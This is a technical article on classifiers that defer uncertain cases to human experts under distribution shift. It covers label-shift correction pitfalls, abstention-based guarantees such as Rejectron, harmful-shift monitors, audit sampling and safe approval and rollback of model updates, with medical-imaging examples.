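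Unlabeled cases can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, the distribution of new scores must be a mixture of the old score distributions for healthy and diseased patients, so if no mixture fits, something else has changed. A good fit doesn't confirm label shift, however. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, describe covariate shift as the only kind of shift identifiable without labels. This seems too strong, because although unlabeled cases can show that the inputs have changed, label shift changes the inputs too, and only labels can show whether the label probabilities for each input stayed the same.

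*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data. Its method doesn't assume a type, but it needs two groups of new cases with different shares of positives and the same distribution of inputs within each class. The operator has to justify that assumption too.

### When false alarms look like disease

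Suppose the disease still affects 10% of patients, but a harmless condition that leaves the same shadows on the image has spread. One in seven healthy patients now has an image that looks exactly like a diseased patient's. This raises the model's false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.20, so it flags 26% of patients. Confusion-matrix estimation uses the old rates, so it gives an estimate that 22.9% of patients have the disease. The model's full scores would not reveal the mistake either, because a real rise to 22.9% would produce exactly the same mix of images.

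Prior correction then multiplies every patient's odds of disease by 2.67. For flagged patients, this moves the probability in the wrong direction.

| Probability of disease | Flagged patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 47.1% | 2.4% |
| Afterwards, according to prior correction | 70.3% | 6.2% |
| Afterwards, in reality | 30.8% | 2.7% |

Suppose the expert has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.92, and a shortage of reviewers has raised the effective cost of deferral to 0.15. According to the corrected probabilities, the model would be right to call a flagged patient diseased 70% of the time, and the expert would be right 84% of the time. This 14-point gain is smaller than the cost of deferral, so the system keeps all flagged patients and tells them that they have the disease. In reality, 69% of them are healthy. The expert would have been right about 88%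 of them, 19 points better than calling them all healthy, so the gain from deferring would have exceeded its cost.

The frozen policy still defers every flagged patient and has a loss of 8.9%, including review costs, compared with 20.0% for the adapted policy. If the deferral cost were 0.05, both policies would defer the flagged patients and the wrong diagnosis would do no harm, so the damage depends on how close the routing decision was.

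The label-free estimate of the model's error rate uses the same assumption, so it rises only from 11% to 12.3%. That increase would not raise much concern, even though the model now wrongly flags or clears 20% of patients.

### Guarantees for a system that may defer more

Unlabeled cases can support a guarantee if the system is allowed to decline some cases. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) states that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either structural assumptions or a learner that can decline cases. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use both. They let the learner decline cases and assume that the correct label for any given input stays the same. The mix of inputs can change in any way, even if an adversary picks the new cases.

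In PQ learning, the learner has labeled cases from $P$, the distribution of old inputs, and unlabeled cases from $Q$, the distribution of new ones. It may answer only a small share of new cases wrongly and decline only a small share of old ones. Without the limit on declined old cases, a learner could meet the requirement by always abstaining, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. In a deferral system, the declined cases go to the expert.

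Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. It fits a classifier $h$ to the labeled cases.
2. It searches the same family of rules for one that agrees with $h$ on the old cases but disagrees with it on many new ones.
3. It declines every case on which the two disagree.
4. It repeats the search among the remaining cases, and stops when no such rule disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the new cases.

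The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the family, so $h$ can fit the old labels perfectly. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the new cases it still answers, the true rule would agree with $h$ on the old cases and disagree with it on many new ones. The search would have found the true rule or another rule like this, and would not have stopped. The algorithm therefore does not have to identify which of the remaining rules is true.

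Suppose the learner has $n$ labeled and $n$ unlabeled cases. Except with a probability of at most $\delta$, it then answers wrongly on at most a share $2b$ of new cases and declines at most a share $b$ of old ones. The value of $b$ is

$$b=2\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8}{n}\ln\frac{16}{\delta}$$

The VC dimension, $d$, measures how complex the family of rules is. A linear rule on nine features has $d=10$. With 100,000 cases of each kind and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem allows wrong answers on 20% of new cases, which is too many to be useful. With ten million of each, it allows 2.3%. Better proofs cannot lower these figures much in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show that for some problems the two shares must total at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$.

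The price in deferrals depends on how different the new inputs are:

$$\text{share of new cases declined}\;\le\;\text{share of old cases declined}+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any set of inputs. If half of a clinic's patients now go through a scanner whose images resemble nothing in the old data, the distance is at least 0.5. A system that defers 2% of old cases may then have to defer more than half of the new ones. But if no input has become more than three times as common as before, the same system defers only 6% of new cases at most. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, explain that no learning algorithm can guarantee few deferrals on new cases in general, since the old and new inputs may not overlap at all.

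Their own algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, is closer to something an operator could build. It groups the cases by the model's answer. Within each group, it trains classifiers to tell new inputs from old ones while avoiding labeling old inputs as new. It then declines the inputs that the classifiers label as new.

In one test, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on handwritten lowercase letters and then added thousands of near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a network that uses only the old data to learn when to abstain, had a reported error rate of 77% on this stream. A threshold set before deployment has the same weakness, because if it accepts one misread image, it will probably accept all the near-copies too. A much simplified version of the researchers' own method declines cases that clearly come from the new stream. With a suitable cut-off, it kept the error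 rate low and declined few old cases.

Real labels are noisy, and this weakens the guarantees considerably. If the best rule in the family is wrong on 2% of old and 2% of new cases, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee both error and rejection rates below 5%. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the sharpest known bound of this kind that an efficient algorithm achieves:

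$$\text{share answered wrongly}\;\le\;\lambda_{\text{test}}+\frac{\lambda_{\text{train}}+\mathrm{opt}}{\eta}+\epsilon$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ are the error rates, on old and new cases respectively, of the rule with the lowest combined error, $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest possible error rate on old cases, and $\eta$ is the share of old cases that the system may decline. If all three error rates are 1% and $\eta$ is 10%, the bound is 21% plus $\epsilon$. Raising $\eta$ to 20% lowers the bound to 11% plus $\epsilon$. The proof also requires the old inputs to follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, which is hard to verify for medical images.

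The same basic limit applies here, because the bound includes the term $\lambda_{\text{test}}$, which depends on the new labels, so an operator can't calculate the bound from unlabeled cases. The harmless condition above, for example, changes what familiar-looking images imply about disease, and an algorithm that looks for unfamiliar inputs would find none. The guarantees also cover only the model's errors, and an expert may be just as poor as the model at reading images from a new scanner.

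Goldwasser and colleagues warn that their approach may decline cases from some groups of people much more often than from others. They recommend collecting better data when the training data underrepresent a group. Deferring a case is milder than leaving it unanswered, but patients in the affected groups might wait longer for a result.

### Letting unlabeled evidence only increase deferral

The abstention results suggest a cautious rule for an operator without new labels. The model keeps a case only if the frozen and adapted policies would both keep it and give the same answer. Every case the frozen policy would defer then still goes to the expert, and adapting on unlabeled cases can only add to them.

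Only adding deferrals limits the possible harm. The model keeps a subset of the cases it kept before and gives the same answers, so it can't make more errors than under the frozen policy. The extra deferrals can add at most their share of the stream multiplied by the sum of the expert's error rate and the review cost. For example, if the system defers another 20% of cases, with an expert error rate of 10% and a review cost of 0.05 per case, the loss rises by at most 3 points. In the example of the harmless condition, this policy would have prevented the whole increase from 8.9% to 20.0%.

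Deferring more cases gives reviewers more work. Suppose a service has 1,000 cases a day, the frozen policy defers 100 and the team can review 150. In the earlier example with four groups of patients, a real rise in disease made it right to defer 38.9% of cases. At that rate, the queue would grow by 239 cases a day, and after five days it would hold about eight days' work. To stay within capacity, the operator can reserve 100 places for the cases that the frozen policy defers and use unlabeled evidence only to fill the other 50. If new deferrals could also displace those 100 cases, the system would again be using unlabeled evidence to stop deferring some cases.

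The system also needs a way to lower deferral after raising it. If it runs a weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and never reverses an increase, the chance of at least one unnecessary increase within a year is 93%. When the disease in the four-group example becomes rare again, a policy that never reverses increases would keep sending the expert a quarter of all cases, even though the model is more accurate on them. That would cause 0.9 additional errors per 100 cases and 250 unnecessary reviews a day. The operator should lower deferral when labels support it, even if unlabeled evidence alone isn't allowed to justify a reduction.

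The policy also depends on the expert still being reliable. More deferral is the wrong response in clinic A, and it may become wrong anywhere if overloaded reviewers make more mistakes. If the labels change while the inputs stay the same, the policy does not adjust. The policy seems a reasonable default for services that have spare review capacity and also check their experts' accuracy.

### Testing for harmful shift

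An ordinary test for a change in the inputs raises an alarm even when the change is harmless. The Detectron, a test by Ginsberg and colleagues that adapts the idea behind Rejectron, is more selective. It trains new classifiers to agree with the model on old labeled data but disagree with it on a small set of new cases. It does the same with a set of old cases that the model has not seen. If the classifiers disagree with the model much more often on the new cases than on these old ones, the old labels no longer determine the answers for the new cases. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron outperformed earlier tests, particularly with as few as ten new cases. An alarm from the Detectron means that the model may be unreliable, but the test does not measure how many errors the model makes.

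Garg and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy on new cases from its confidence. If the model was right on 90% of old cases, they find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceeded. If 82% of new cases exceed that level, they estimate the new accuracy at 82%. In their tests, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method would be a poor check on entropy minimization, which raises the model's confidence and so would raise the estimate even if accuracy stayed the same or fell.

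With labels, an operator can test directly for a rise in errors, using a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that several later papers extend. The monitor computes an upper bound $U_0$ on the model's average loss in the old data and a lower bound $L_t$ on its average loss since deployment. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U_0+\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every case without raising the chance of a false alarm above the chosen level. This requires no assumption about the kind of shift.

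*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts where the first one makes large errors. The method uses old labeled data to choose a cut-off for these predictions, flags new cases above it, and monitors the share flagged. The second model can be quite inaccurate as long as it ranks most cases correctly. However, the false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common after deployment. In simulated streams, the share of flagged cases that were harmless usually stayed below 25% but sometimes reached 40%.

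The basic limit also applies to such a monitor. If it treats patients the model flags as suspect, it reacts the same way to the harmless condition and to a real rise in disease to 22.9%, even though the model's error rate is 20% in one case and 12.3% in the other.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to models that change during use. The method uses the model's uncertainty as the warning sign and the old labeled data to choose a new cut-off for each version of the model. Resetting the cut-off can correct for a general rise in confidence, but probably not for one that affects only the new inputs. The method's assumption is weaker, because it allows more false suspicions if the monitor also misses enough real errors. But it still involves the true losses on new cases, so an operator can't confirm it without labels.

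A few labels make the assumption unnecessary. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a helper model guess the labels of many cases and use a small labeled sample to correct its bias. With $N$ unlabeled and $n$ labeled cases, a guessed label $\tilde y$ and a weight $\eta$ for the guesses, the estimated loss is

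$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\big)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)-\eta\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\Big]$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the helper's guesses imply an error rate of 8% on the unlabeled cases. On the labeled cases, they imply 9%, but the true rate for those cases is 12%. The corrected estimate for the unlabeled cases is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%. This estimate is right on average even if the helper is bad, and a good helper makes it more precise.

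In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photographs and monitored the model using one labeled and 15 unlabeled images at each step. The model's average loss crossed the limit at step 600. A monitor that used both kinds of images raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labeled images did so at about step 800. The method of Schirmer and colleagues, which used no labels, raised no alarm during the test. The unlabeled images therefore sped up detection only modestly, and the labels mattered more. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would have delayed the alarms further.

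All these monitors average the loss since deployment, so they can be very slow to detect a recent increase. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 100,000 cases and then doubles, and the operator tolerates a rise of 3 percentage points. Even with a label for every case, the average passes 13% only after about 43,000 more cases. Restarting the monitor regularly would help, but the operator must then divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

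### Auditing kept cases

The labels for these checks should come from a random audit sample of the cases that the model keeps. Estimating an accuracy of 90% to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

$$\frac{1.96^2\times 0.90\times 0.10}{0.03^2}\approx 384$$

labels. If the model keeps 1,000 cases a day, auditing 1% of them takes 39 days and auditing 5% takes eight. An update that adds 2 errors per 100 kept cases would cause about 780 additional errors in 39 days but 160 in eight. Each estimate needs the same number of labels at either rate, though auditing 5% of cases all year takes about 18,000 labels instead of 3,650.

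If 1% of kept patients are diseased, 384 labels include only about four diseased patients, too few to measure how often the model misses the disease. The operator can audit higher-scoring patients more often and correct for the uneven sampling with importance weighting. The sample still needs some low-scoring patients, because a new kind of missed case would appear among them.

An audit should also record what the expert would have answered, and its labels need to come from a source other than that expert. Otherwise it can't show whether the model or the expert is better on the cases the model keeps. When outcomes take years to appear, such as cancers that develop after a clear screening result, a panel of additional readers can provide earlier but less certain labels.

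### Comparing two policies on the same cases

Before introducing an updated policy, an operator can run it alongside the old one on every case while acting only on the old policy's decisions. When both policies keep a case and give the same answer, or both defer it to the same expert, their losses are equal. To compare the policies, the operator therefore needs labels only for the cases they route or answer differently. If either policy would defer such a case, the operator also needs the expert's answer.

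Suppose the old and new policies disagree on 5% of cases, and only the new policy is right in 60% of these, while only the old one is right in the other 40%. The new policy is then 1 percentage point more accurate over all cases. About 96 labeled disagreements are needed for this difference to equal two standard errors. At 1,000 cases a day, that many disagreements occur within two days. If the cases to label were chosen at random, about 2,000 labels would be needed, because the policies agree on most cases.

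The comparison shows which policy is better, but both may have become unacceptable, so the random audit has to continue. A silent run also doesn't show how a larger review load would affect the queue or the experts' accuracy. The operator could test that by first using the new policy on a small share of cases.

### Limiting, approving and reversing updates

An operator can limit how many cases each update may route or answer differently. If the limit is 2% of the stream, one update can add at most 2 errors per 100 cases. But 20 such updates could change 40% of all decisions, so the operator should measure the change from the last policy verified on labeled cases, not just from the previous version.

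A series of updates can also lower accuracy even if each update passes a test. Suppose the operator accepts any update that is at most 1 point less accurate than its predecessor. Ten updates that each lose 0.8 points would all pass and together lower accuracy from 90% to 82%. Medical researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without guarantees on the rate of wrong approvals. Two policies with such guarantees controlled it and still approved most useful updates.

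However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier guarantees of this kind hold only if all the data come from one unchanging distribution. An operator who updates because conditions have changed cannot rely on these guarantees.

Both papers address the regulatory problem that software is much easier to change after approval than a drug or a traditional medical device. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers state in advance what kinds of change they plan and how they will keep the device safe and effective. For a deferral system, such a plan could specify the audit rate, the maximum size of an update and the result that triggers a return to an earlier version.

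The operator has to store the model, the deferral rule, the thresholds and the estimated class frequencies together as one version to be able to return to an earlier policy, since each part works only with the others. Going back would restore the best policy in the example of the harmless condition, but in the four-group example, where the disease really had become more common, it would raise the overall error rate from 7.5% to 9.0%. If it is unclear after an alarm which policy is at fault, the operator can send the cases on which the two policies disagree to the expert, within the team's capacity, until there are enough labels to decide.
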